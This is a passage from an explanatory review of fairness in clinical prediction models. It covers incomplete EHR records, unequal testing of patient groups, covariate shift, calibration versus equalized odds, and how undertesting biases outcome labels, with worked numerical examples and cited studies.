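Errors were larger for patients with lower scores. The Charlson index adds up a patient's serious illnesses, and doctors and researchers use it to estimate the risk of death. When Lee and colleagues calculated it from the EHR alone, the index was 2.24 points too low for Florida patients with scores under 10%, and 0.34 points too low for patients with scores of at least 80%. For 42 common conditions and drugs, the EHR agreed acceptably with the combined data when scores were about 30% or higher.

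The ethnic group with the most fragmented records differed between the two states. In Florida, 28% of Black patients, 25% of White patients and 17% of Hispanic patients reached the 30% mark by the study's counts, although its text describes White patients as better covered than Black patients. In Louisiana, Hispanic patients were the most likely to reach it, and fewer than 20% of Black patients did. The pattern may depend on which hospitals belong to a network and who uses them, so developers would have to check it locally.

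Researchers sometimes deal with fragmented records by studying only patients whose records look complete. This makes the data more accurate but can exclude the patients who already receive the least care. Lee and colleagues trained a model to identify patients with adequate records without using insurance claims. It wrongly rejected 60% of the Hispanic patients with adequate records, compared with 35% of White and 25% of Black patients. They then retrained it with adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model when its output reveals a patient's group. This narrowed the gap between groups, but largely by raising the error rate to about 50% for White and Black patients, while the rate for Hispanic patients fell to 46%.

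A high score doesn't mean a patient has good access, either. A woman who sees a doctor only once in a year, at a clinic in the network, has a score of 100%, but she may still have diabetes that nobody has checked for.

### Tests that nobody orders

Cost and distance should matter less once a patient is in the hospital, and any remaining differences in testing are more likely to come from the staff. Pradhan and colleagues looked for differences in how often doctors measured lactate in 15,601 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the intensive care unit of a Boston hospital. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and guidelines recommend testing for it to diagnose septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis.

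The researchers had expected differences by race, sex and language, but found few. Black patients had 19% higher odds than White patients of getting the test on the first day. Asian and Hispanic patients had about the same odds as White patients, and patients with limited English had about the same odds as fluent speakers. Among patients who had the first test, the number of measurements per day did not differ significantly by race or language. Women had 6% fewer measurements than men, and privately insured patients had 7% more than others. The difference was much larger for patients with planned admissions, who had 70% more measurements than those with unplanned admissions.

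The result for Black patients contradicts the usual expectation that minority patients get fewer tests. It could reflect differences in illness that the adjustment missed, since lactate levels were somewhat higher among non-White patients than White patients. The data also come from one hospital and include only people who reached intensive care. Barriers to access would mostly affect sepsis patients who arrived too late or never arrived, and those patients are not among the 15,601.

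Testing gaps are common even in intensive care. About 60% of the patients had no lactate result on the second day. Often this is probably because the patient improved and doctors stopped measuring, so a model can reasonably learn to treat a missing test as a sign of recovery. But if doctors retest women less often than equally sick men, the model will overestimate how well women are doing, though only slightly if the difference is 6%.

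### What incomplete records do to predictions

Zink and colleagues also tested whether poor access makes predictions worse. They took 52,046 participants with no type 2 diabetes in their EHRs and trained models to predict who would get a recorded diagnosis within two years. The inputs, drawn from the previous two years of records, included diagnoses, test results, numbers of procedures and drugs, age, gender, race and ethnicity. The best model, a form of logistic regression that drops inputs of little use, had an AUC of 0.754.

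The AUC was somewhat lower for the low-access groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sensitivity differed much more. At the chosen threshold, the model identified 66.4% of new diabetes cases among people with standard care, 58.2% among those with cost-constrained care and 57.0% among those with delayed care. If the model were used to invite people for early treatment, it would miss a larger share of future patients among those who already struggle to get care.

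The researchers then gave the model the conditions that participants reported in the survey. Sensitivity in the cost-constrained group rose by 11.2 percentage points, to 69.4%, and the gaps between the access groups shrank greatly or disappeared. This suggests that missing diagnoses caused part of the problem, but there are reasons to be cautious about both the gap and the improvement.

Age alone could produce much of the gap. People with standard care were 58 years old on average, compared with 50 in the cost-constrained group and 45 in the delayed care group. Diabetes becomes more common with age, and the model used age as an input, so it would tend to give younger people lower scores even if every record were complete. With a single threshold for everyone, fewer of the younger people who go on to develop diabetes would reach it. Fewer healthy people would reach it too, which is consistent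 with the slightly fewer false alarms in the low-access groups. The researchers did not report a comparison of people of the same age, which they would have needed to separate the effect of age from that of access.

The number of cases is also small, with only about 310 participants (0.6%) getting a new diagnosis. Based on the incidence in each group, there were roughly 140 cases with standard care and 130 with delayed care. Sensitivity is a share of these cases, so the ordinary 95% confidence intervals would run from about 59 to 74% for standard care and from about 48 to 66% for delayed care. The published intervals are much narrower, at 65.9 to 67.0% and 56.3 to 57.7%. The standard formula gives such narrow intervals if the sample size is everyone in the group, including the thousands of people who never developed diabetes and can't affect sensitivity. If only the cases are counted, the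 gap of 9.4 points could plausibly lie anywhere from about −2 to 21 points.

The improvement from self-reports amounts to about 18 extra cases in the cost-constrained group. It is somewhat easier to trust than the gap, because both versions of the model made predictions for the same people, so age can't explain the change. But the survey asked about type 2 diabetes and pre-diabetes, and the researchers say they added all the self-reported conditions. Some participants may already have been diagnosed with diabetes by a doctor outside the network. If a diagnosis then appeared in their EHR within two years, the study would count it as new, even though their survey answers would already have disclosed the disease. For these people, the survey would have added information missing from the record, which is useful to a hospital, but it would not have helped the model predict new disease.

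Studies of other conditions also link social disadvantage to model errors, but do not show that missing records cause them. *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* compared dementia predictions for people of high and low socioeconomic status in a research cohort and in a wider patient population. Error rates were higher for the low-status group in every case except one type of model in the wider population. The paper attributes this more to the much smaller number of low-status people in both datasets than to gaps in their records.

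Juhn and colleagues found that models predicting severe asthma attacks in children performed worse for those of lower socioeconomic status, a result that *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* compares with its own. These children's records also more often lacked relevant information, such as how severe their asthma was. The asthma study was too small to establish that the missing information caused the worse performance.

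*Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* found the opposite pattern for childhood obesity, where its models did slightly better for African American patients and patients on Medicaid than for the population as a whole. Models of obesity and asthma may need different information. Clinics weigh and measure children at most checkups, so even a short record may contain enough data for an obesity model, while the severity of a child's asthma often becomes clear only over several visits.

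## How different covariate distributions affect a model

Suppose every record were complete and every outcome label correct. Patient groups could still differ in their covariates, for instance because one group sees doctors later and arrives sicker, and a model could still make more errors for one group than for another. Researchers call the simplest case covariate shift, which is a covariate disparity without any conditional difference:

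P(X | A = 1) ≠ P(X | A = 2), while P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X)

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a model's average error in each group into variance, bias and noise. Variance comes from which patients happened to be in the training data. Bias, used here in the statistical sense rather than to mean prejudice, comes from a model too simple to capture the true relationship between covariates and risk. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because patients with identical covariates can have different outcomes. A difference in P(X) can make any of the three larger in one group.

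### Too few patients in one region

Suppose a model estimates risk for patients with severe kidney damage, and its training data include 50 of them. If their true risk is 20%, chance could easily put the estimate anywhere from 9% to 31%. With 5,000 such patients, the range would narrow to 19% to 21%. If most patients with severe kidney damage belong to one group, this error mostly affects that group.

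Under covariate shift, a model can learn about patients in one group from similar patients in any other. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that a model trained on a single group could in theory work for everyone, as long as group membership adds no information about risk and the training data cover the full range of covariates. A small minority group can therefore get better predictions than a larger group if more of the training patients resemble its members.

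Hospital data loosely fit this account. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 71%. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates even though similar shares of them died (10.9% and 10.3%). Some of the gaps in error between groups shrank as the researchers added training data.

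In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a group's share of the training images from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. A model that detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays was equally accurate for older patients whatever their share. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training set contained none from that source. The researchers attribute the difference to how far apart two groups are in a model's internal representation, the numbers into which it converts each image. When the groups overlap there, examples from one also improve predictions for the other. Each model had already trained on a random sample of the full dataset before the shares changed, so the experiment doesn't show that developers can safely leave a group out.

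Having no training examples of a group with a particular disease seems to be a harder problem than having few. In *How machine learning models can amplify inequities in medical diagnosis and treatment*, Nadis describes how Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues at MIT tested 20 algorithms on a dozen datasets. Changing the models helped when a group had few examples in the training data. Nothing they tried helped when, for example, the data included men with pneumonia but no women with it.

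Adding training data from another hospital may not improve a model's accuracy for every patient group. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, the extra patients raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but lowered it almost every time for patients recorded as "Other". Across 12 hospitals, increasing a group's share or number of patients in the training data did not reliably improve accuracy for that group. The test sets had only 400 patients, so some of the changes in small groups may be due to chance.

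### A model too simple for every region

Suppose a disease has severities from 1 to 5, and a patient's true risk of hospital admission is 2% times the severity squared. Patients with good access to care are spread evenly over severities 1 to 3. Patients with poor access reach care later, so they are spread evenly over severities 3 to 5. A model's developers predict risk from severity by fitting a straight line to data from the patients with good access.

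| Severity | True risk | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 8% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 18% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 32% | 25.3% |
| 5 | 50% | 33.3% |

The line is never off by more than 1.4 percentage points for patients with good access, so a developer who tested it on them would be satisfied. But it is almost 17 points too low for the sickest patients in the other group, and fitting it to a million more patients with good access would not correct that error.

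*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) recounts a result that Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000. With enough data, a model of the wrong form learns the best approximation for the training patients, which may be poor for patients elsewhere in the range. Reweighting the training patients can move the line towards the sicker group. If the model has the right form, it learns the true relationship, and the shift does no lasting harm. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a version of this second claim for a wide class of problems. The remaining error is inversely proportional to the number of training patients, but it is larger when those patients provide little information about the region where the model will be used.

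Developers rarely know the right form, so they often choose a flexible model that can fit many shapes. This reduces bias but tends to increase variance, since a flexible model depends more on having patients in each region. For a group in a region with little data, predictions are therefore prone to bias if the model is less flexible and to high variance if it is more flexible.

### Unequal error rates from a perfect model

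In this example, the developers have unlimited data, and their model gives every patient's exact risk. Patients have a risk of either 10% or 30%, and the hospital flags everyone above 20%. Group 1 is split evenly between the two risk levels. In group 2, 80% of patients are at low risk and 20% are at high risk.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At 10% risk, not flagged | 500 | 800 |
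| At 30% risk, flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Have the condition | 200 | 140 |
| Flagged and have the condition | 150 | 60 |
| Flagged but do not have it | 350 | 140 |
| Sensitivity | 150/200 = 75% | 60/140 = 43% |
| False positive rate | 350/800 = 44% | 140/860 = 16% |
| Share of flagged patients with the condition | 150/500 = 30% | 60/200 = 30% |

Sensitivity and the false positive rate (the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags) differ widely between the groups, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the hospital treats patients with the same risk identically. Sensitivity is low in group 2 because most of its cases (80 of 140) occur among its many low-risk patients.

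It isn't clear which group the model serves worse. Group 2 has lower sensitivity and a slightly lower AUC (0.63 against 0.66), but the model classifies 78% of group 2 patients correctly, compared with 60% of group 1 patients.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a fair rule applies the same standard to everyone near the decision threshold. Sensitivity and the false positive rate also depend on how many patients lie far above or below the threshold, so they can differ between groups with different mixes of patients even when the standard is the same. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

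If patients with poor access really are sicker, they resemble group 1, and this effect alone would usually raise the model's sensitivity for them. When a model misses more cases in a sicker group, the result therefore needs another explanation, such as incomplete records or a poorly fitting model. In a younger group, the same effect can lower sensitivity, as it may have done in the All of Us diabetes study.

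### Equalized odds against calibration

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion that requires the same sensitivity and false positive rate in every group. Equal calibration, another criterion, requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in every group. The perfect model in the example satisfies equal calibration but not equalized odds.

An equation restated in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows why the two conflict. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group with the condition, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged patients who have it:

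False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

For group 1 this gives 0.20/0.80 × 0.70/0.30 × 0.75 = 0.44, and for group 2 it gives 0.14/0.86 × 0.70/0.30 × 0.43 = 0.16. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the model produces no false positives.

The equation uses PPV, which can differ between groups even when a model is perfectly calibrated. In the example, both groups have a PPV of 30% only because every flagged patient has a risk of 30%. If half of group 1's flagged patients had a risk of 50% instead, its PPV would be 40% and the model could still be perfectly calibrated. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) develops a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions with equal predictive values, which an ordinary threshold does not guarantee. But Jon Kleinberg and colleagues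 proved that a similar conflict exists for calibrated scores, and *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) found that calibration is hard to reconcile even with a looser requirement, in which only a weighted sum of the two error rates has to be equal across groups.

The hospital in the example could still enforce equalized odds. One way is to flag a random 70% of the high-risk patients in group 1, and all the high-risk patients plus a random 17% of the low-risk patients in group 2. Both groups would then have a sensitivity of 53% and a false positive rate of 31%. But the hospital would turn away 148 patients with a 30% risk and test 138 with a 10% risk. With about as many tests as before (690 instead of 700), it would find 179 cases instead of 210.

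That argument against enforcing equalized odds is strong for a perfect model but weaker for real ones, because a calibrated model can still fail seriously. Suppose a model ignored all the medical information about patients in group 2 and gave each of them the group's average risk of 14%. Its scores would be calibrated, since 14% of these patients have the condition, but it would flag none of them and miss all 200 high-risk patients. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point with a bank that scores loan applicants by neighbourhood alone, and note that developers can cause such harm by accident if they leave out important predictors.

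The choice between criteria also depends on how the scores will be used. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* considers models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Calibration matters most when some ethnic groups wait much longer for a bed, because a distorted score would move a whole group up or down the queue. If the concern is that doctors will wrongly send people home, the share of true admissions that the model misses matters more.

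### What a gap in performance can show

Hospitals and regulators often check fairness by computing a model's performance separately for each group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect real disparities. They examined several ways groups can differ, and the best possible model did not guarantee equal performance in any of them. Under covariate shift, this model is always calibrated in each group but generally violates equalized odds.

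They propose adding a weighted comparison. An evaluator weights the whole patient population so that its covariates match those of one group, then compares the model's performance on the weighted population with its actual performance on that group. In the two-risk example, weighting all 2,000 patients so that 80% are at low risk gives a sensitivity of 43%, the same as group 2's, so the difference in covariates explains the whole gap. For the model that scored group 1 correctly but gave everyone in group 2 a score of 14%, the weighted sensitivity would be 31%, while group 2's actual sensitivity would be 0%. The comparison would therefore reveal a problem that the calibration check did not show.

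Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a good model from a bad one that treats both groups alike. A model that flagged low-risk patients instead of high-risk ones would pass, because its errors would depend on the covariates in the same way in each group. The straight line in the severity example would pass too, so evaluators still have to check whether the model fits.

An evaluator can compare predicted and observed risk within narrower sets of patients, as *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) does. The evaluator could define these sets by income or another measure of social position, even if the model does not use it as an input. Among patients at severity 5, for example, the straight line would predict a risk of 33%, while the hospital would observe 50%.

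The covariate shift assumption can also fail. Pfohl and colleagues applied their comparison to American census survey data rather than medical records. When they predicted whether people had public health insurance, differences in covariates generally did not explain the gaps between racial and ethnic groups, and adding group membership to the model improved predictions for nearly every group. Covariates explained more of the gaps when they predicted income. People with the same recorded covariates can evidently have different chances of public coverage, so it would be unwise to assume that covariates account for every gap in a medical model.

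A test that finds no gap can also mislead. *KAISEN* (2026) lists three possible reasons for this result, all of which produce the same printed output: there is no disparity, the evaluator looked at the wrong characteristics, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything.

### Moving a model between hospitals

Covariate distributions can differ between patient groups in the same place, and also between the place where developers train a model and the hospital that uses it. Both kinds of shift can occur together, and a model that was fair where it was trained may not be fair at the hospital that uses it.

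The two-risk example also applies to hospitals. If a hospital with group 1's mix of patients shared its perfect model with a hospital that had group 2's mix, sensitivity would fall from 75% to 43%, but calibration would stay perfect. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) argues that this pattern is typical of prognosis, where the covariates help cause a later outcome. In diagnosis, the disease causes the covariates, such as a fever or a cough, so a different mix of patients typically changes calibration instead of sensitivity.

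Suppose a symptom occurs in 75% of people with an infection and 44% of people without it. In a hospital where 20% of patients are infected, a patient with the symptom has a 30% risk of infection. In a hospital where only 10% are infected, her risk is 16%. A model that still gives her a score of 30% in the second hospital has the same sensitivity as before but is badly calibrated. P(Y|X) has changed along with P(X), so this is not strictly covariate shift.

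In practice, moving a model to a new site tends to change several things at once. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, used 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two American states to train a model to recognise skin conditions. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new cases from the same service and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common than among American patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even for the same condition.

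Their second model predicted which patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. The researchers trained it in general units at a Boston hospital and tested it in the hospital's cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but patients aged 45 to 64 had worse predictions than other ages in the general units and better ones in the cardiac units. A hospital that checked only the size of the gap would have missed this change.

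Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to enforce equalized odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units it rose to 11.4. The adjustment relied on relationships between age, covariates and outcomes that did not hold for cardiac patients. Both experiments compared patients by age and sex, not by race or ethnicity, and the data did not record social conditions. The experiments show that fairness can fail to transfer, but they do not measure how often it fails for patients with poor access to care.

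*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* later reported similar problems with a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. Researchers applied the model to patients of the Veterans Health Administration, the public health system for American veterans, where prolonged use was more common. The AUC fell, differences between subgroups grew, and the model underestimated risk for vulnerable patients such as those with depression. Differences in AUC persisted after the researchers retrained the model on local data.

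To find out what went wrong at a new site, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the change in a model's average error in two:

Change in error = part due to P(X) + part due to P(Y|X)

A method called SHIFT splits a change in a model's performance into two parts. The first is the change that would occur if only the mix of patients differed, and the second is the change added by a new relationship between covariates and outcomes. SHIFT tests whether either part has made performance much worse in any sizeable subgroup, then searches for the covariates responsible. This can reveal harm that is not visible in overall performance, as when accuracy drops only from 85% to 83% but falls steeply for a few patients. Users have to choose the minimum subgroup size in advance, and a small immigrant community could easily fall below it.

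## How unequal testing and spending distort outcome labels

Comparing predicted risk with observed outcomes works only if the outcome labels are right. In hospital data, a label often depends on whether a doctor ordered a test, so a group that gets fewer tests can have more cases missing from the labels.

### Why untested patients count as healthy

To train a model that predicts sepsis, developers need to know which past patients had it. Chang and colleagues point out that having doctors read every chart is too expensive for a large database. Developers usually write a rule that searches the EHR for particular test results instead. A patient who never had the test can't satisfy the rule, so her label is negative. Models that predict hospital-acquired infections often get their labels the same way.

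Let T equal 1 if a patient had the test and 0 if she did not. If the test is always accurate, the outcome label Ỹ is:

Ỹ = Y × T

A positive label therefore always means disease, but a negative label can mean either that the patient was healthy or that nobody checked.

Developers could avoid this problem by training only on tested patients. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, warn that doing so may discard much of the data and produce a model that fails on untested patients. If doctors order blood cultures mainly for people with a fever, for example, the remaining data will include few infected people without one. (Chang and Wiens propose a training method that estimates the missing labels instead.)

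### Disparate censorship and undertesting

Statisticians call an outcome censored when nobody has observed it. Disparate censorship, a term that Chang and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a difference between groups in testing rates:

P(T = 1 | A = 1) ≠ P(T = 1 | A = 2)

Undertesting is testing one group less often than another at the same level of risk. If r is a patient's risk given her covariates, doctors undertest group 2 when, over some range of r:

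P(T = 1 | r, A = 2) < P(T = 1 | r, A = 1)

A difference in testing rates between groups and a difference in care between patients with the same risk can each occur without the other. For example, suppose a hospital tests everyone whose risk is above 20%. If 30% of older patients and 10% of younger patients are above that threshold, the testing rates differ, but patients with the same risk get the same care.

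Suppose doctors test group 1 patients whose risk is above 20%, but test group 2 patients only if their risk is above 40%. If group 2 is sicker, 30% of each group could be above its threshold. The testing rates would then be equal, even though group 2 patients with a risk between 20% and 40% would not be tested and group 1 patients with the same risk would be. A hospital that compared only overall testing rates would miss this difference.

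Undertesting distorts labels only when it causes doctors to miss cases. If all the untested patients are healthy, their negative labels are correct. Undertesting can result from biased decisions by doctors or from poor access, because a patient who can't afford the visit doesn't get the test.

### What a model learns from missed cases

Suppose an infection affects 100 of every 1,000 patients in each of two groups. Testing finds 90 of these cases in group 1 and 60 in group 2.

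| Per 1,000 patients | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 100 | 100 |
| Infected, with a positive label | 90 | 60 |
| Infected, with a negative label | 10 | 40 |
| True risk | 10% | 10% |
| Risk according to the labels | 9% | 6% |

Suppose for simplicity that everyone has the same symptoms. If another covariate, such as a patient's clinic or language, reveals her group, the model will learn a risk of 9% for group 1 and 6% for group 2. A hospital that treats everyone with a score above 7% will then treat all of group 1 and none of group 2.

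If no covariate reveals a patient's group, the model can only learn the average across groups. With groups of equal size, it will predict a 7.5% risk for everyone, and the hospital will treat both groups. This prediction is still too low, but by the same amount for everyone. If the threshold were 8%, the hospital would treat nobody.

An ordinary fairness check would not detect the problem because it relies on the same labels. The model that separates the groups predicts a 6% risk for group 2, and 6% of that group's labels are positive, so its calibration there looks perfect.

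The error can also grow over time. If the hospital uses the scores to decide whom to test, it will test group 2 even less, and the next model's labels will include fewer of that group's infections. Chang and colleagues describe this as a harmful feedback loop.

### When a model can tell groups apart

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, use the term subgroup separability for how easily a model can identify a patient's group from the covariates. They express its effect with the law of total probability, written here for the outcome label:

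P(Ỹ | X) = P(Ỹ | X, A = 1) × P(A = 1 | X) + P(Ỹ | X, A = 2) × P(A = 2 | X)

In the infection example, a patient whose covariates imply an 80% chance that she is in group 2 would get a score of 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 6% = 6.6%. The more clearly her covariates identify her group, the closer her score is to that group's distorted rate.

Their experiment, first published in 2023, used eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient characteristic. The researchers changed the labels of a random 25% of the sick patients in one group to negative, then tested the trained models against the original labels. They also trained models to predict a patient's group from the image. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. For distinguishing White from non-White patients in chest X-rays, it was about 0.94 in one dataset and 0.95 in another.

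The false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further as the groups became easier to tell apart, while the other group was mostly unaffected. When a model can't tell the groups apart, the correct labels in one group also improve its predictions for the other.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, found that the size of the mislabelled group matters too. They trained models to classify breast tissue on mammograms as dense or not dense. They grouped the images in two ways, by the three scanner manufacturers, which a model could tell apart perfectly, and into random thirds, which it could not tell apart at all. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the second-densest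 of four categories as not dense. They then set the decision threshold so that 10% of non-dense images in a validation set would be false positives, once using correct validation labels and once using equally biased ones.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | Sensitivity without label bias | Sensitivity, threshold from correct labels | Sensitivity, threshold from biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
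| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

For the two small groups, the model learned to give lower scores to dense images from the mislabelled scanner, but the threshold depended mainly on the much larger number of Hologic images. Sensitivity therefore fell even when the threshold came from correct labels.

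When the researchers mislabelled Hologic images, most of the harm came from how the threshold was set. A dense image mislabelled as not dense looks like a false positive if the model gives it a high score. The validation set contained many such images, so the researchers had to raise the threshold to keep the apparent false positive rate at 10%. The model then missed nearly half of the dense Hologic images. A hospital could cause the same harm by using biased labels to choose a threshold, even if its model ranks patients well.

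Both studies added false labels to images, so they show how the mechanism works but not how common it is in EHR data. Jones and Glocker also chose the mislabelled patients at random. Real undertesting may miss some kinds of patients more than others, such as those with mild disease or those who live far from a clinic, and which patients are missed affects what a model learns.

### Ranking patients across groups

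Chang and colleagues examine how undertesting affects the way a model ranks patients. Each group's AUC compares only patients within that group, but a hospital with 50 places in a programme has to rank everyone together, so the researchers also use the cross-group AUC, or xAUC. This is the probability that a random patient with the condition from group 1 scores higher than a random patient without it from group 2. Swapping the groups gives a second value. If the two values differ, one group's sick patients are less likely to score above the other group's healthy patients than the other way round.

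In one of the paper's three settings, the groups have the same P(X) and P(Y|X), and the model does not use group membership as an input. The model therefore can't treat the groups differently, so even severe undertesting creates no gap in ranking. The infection example in which everyone receives a score of 7.5% is a case of this setting.

The other two settings are a covariate disparity, where only P(X) differs, and a conditional difference, where only P(Y|X) differs. The researchers prove that undertesting can be harmless to ranking in these settings too, but only under certain conditions.

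### Why it matters which group goes untested

Suppose two groups of patients have a disease that is either moderate or severe. In both groups, the chance of needing urgent treatment is 20% for patients with moderate disease and 40% for those with severe disease. One group has more patients with severe disease, perhaps because its members reach care later. Doctors find every urgent case in one group but miss 75% of them in the other.

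| | Moderate severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20% | 40% |
| Share of patients from the higher-risk group | 20% | 80% |
| Positive labels if doctors undertest the higher-risk group | 17% | 16% |
| Positive labels if doctors undertest the lower-risk group | 8% | 34% |

If doctors undertest the higher-risk group, most of the missing cases are at high severity, where most patients belong to that group. The model then learns that severe patients need treatment slightly less often than moderate ones and ranks them below moderate ones. If doctors undertest the lower-risk group, most of the missing cases are at moderate severity, so the scores are too low but severe patients still rank first.

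Chang and colleagues prove a formal version of this result. When only P(X) differs between groups, the gaps in AUC and cross-group AUC shrink to zero with enough data, provided that testing misses no cases or that the higher-risk group's testing threshold is no higher than the lower-risk group's. The proof assumes that risk scores follow bell curves of equal width.

They then ran simulations with 2,000 training patients, half from each group on average, and measured performance against the true conditions. A patient was sick if her risk score reached 5. Doctors tested everyone above a group's testing threshold and a random 5% of the people below it. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 for one group produced these median results:

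| Testing | AUC, lower-risk group | AUC, higher-risk group | Gap in AUC | Gap in cross-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed cases | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| Higher-risk group undertested | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| Lower-risk group undertested | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.010 | 0.057 |

Undertesting the higher-risk group did much more damage, as expected from the theory. But AUC was lower in the lower-risk group, even though all of that group's labels were correct. The model wasn't given each patient's group, so false labels from one group also affected its scores for the other. The lower-risk group had few sick patients, and most of them had scores just above 5, where the false labels were concentrated. More of the higher-risk group's sick patients had scores above 7 and correct labels. The group with the lower AUC is therefore not necessarily the one that doctors undertest.

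The comparison is also uneven because the higher-risk group had many more cases to miss. At a threshold of 7, about 68% of the higher-risk group's labels were wrong when it was undertested, compared with 26% for the lower-risk group. When the shares of wrong labels were similar (14.5% in the higher-risk group and 16.2% in the lower-risk group), the gap in AUC was 0.008 whichever group was undertested. The number of missed cases therefore seems to explain much of the difference in these simulations.

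The gaps also depended on how far apart the groups' covariates were. With the higher-risk group's threshold fixed at 6.6, the gaps in AUC and cross-group AUC were 0.01 and 0.06 when the spread within each group was wide, but 0.09 and 0.22 when it was narrow and the groups overlapped less. So if delayed care makes one group sicker, undertesting that group can make a model's rankings more unequal than the same testing rule would if the groups were alike.

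### When doctors look for the wrong symptoms

When P(Y|X) differs, the result depends on whether doctors choose whom to test using the same combination of symptoms that indicates the disease. Chang and colleagues describe two boundaries in the space of covariates, a disease boundary that separates sick patients from healthy ones and a testing boundary that separates tested patients from untested ones. If the boundaries are parallel within each group, any cases doctors miss are the mildest, so the ranking of patients within the group stays correct.

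Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man is having a heart attack if 2 × chest pain + breathlessness exceeds 10, and a woman is having one if chest pain + 2 × breathlessness exceeds 10. Doctors test everyone for whom 2 × chest pain + breathlessness exceeds 12. This test rule weights the two symptoms the same way as the heart attack rule for men, so doctors miss only the men who score between 10 and 12.

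For women, the disease and testing boundaries are not parallel. A woman with chest pain of 1 and breathlessness of 8 scores 17 on the women's disease scale, far above the boundary, but only 10 on the testing scale, so she is not tested and gets a negative label. A woman with chest pain of 5 and breathlessness of 3 scores 11 on the disease scale, barely over the boundary, but 13 on the testing scale, so she is tested and gets a positive label. A model trained on these labels will rank the milder case as higher risk.

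In the simulations, the researchers rotated one group's disease boundary, changing which covariates indicated disease, but kept the testing boundary fixed. The table shows that group's AUC when the rotation involved four of the ten covariates. The other group's AUC was always 0.977.

| Angle between the boundaries | Same testing threshold for both groups | Stricter threshold for the rotated group |
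|---|---|---|
| 0° (parallel) | 0.976 | 0.834 |
| 90° | 0.914 | 0.763 |
| 180° | 0.844 | 0.710 |

When doctors looked for the wrong symptoms, using the same testing threshold for everyone did not prevent a gap between groups. A hospital could therefore apply one testing rule to all patients and still produce less accurate labels for one group.

In the parallel case with a stricter threshold, the AUCs were 0.834 and 0.977, although under the theorem there should be no gap with enough data. The groups had the same covariates and the same disease boundary, so a model without access to group membership would have ranked patients equally well in both groups. The model must therefore have had access to group membership, which the theorem allows, and 2,000 training patients were evidently too few for the gap to disappear.

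### How far the theory applies to patients

Both theorems assume perfect separability, meaning that the covariates (together with group membership, when P(Y|X) differs) determine exactly who is sick. A perfect model would then have an AUC of 1 within every group and across groups, so any gap would indicate a problem. In practice, patients with identical records often have different outcomes. In the earlier example of a perfect model, where patients had a risk of either 10% or 30%, the cross-group AUC was 0.79 for sick patients from group 1 against healthy patients from group 2, and 0.50 the other way round. That gap came entirely from the mix of patients in each group, so more testing would not remove it.

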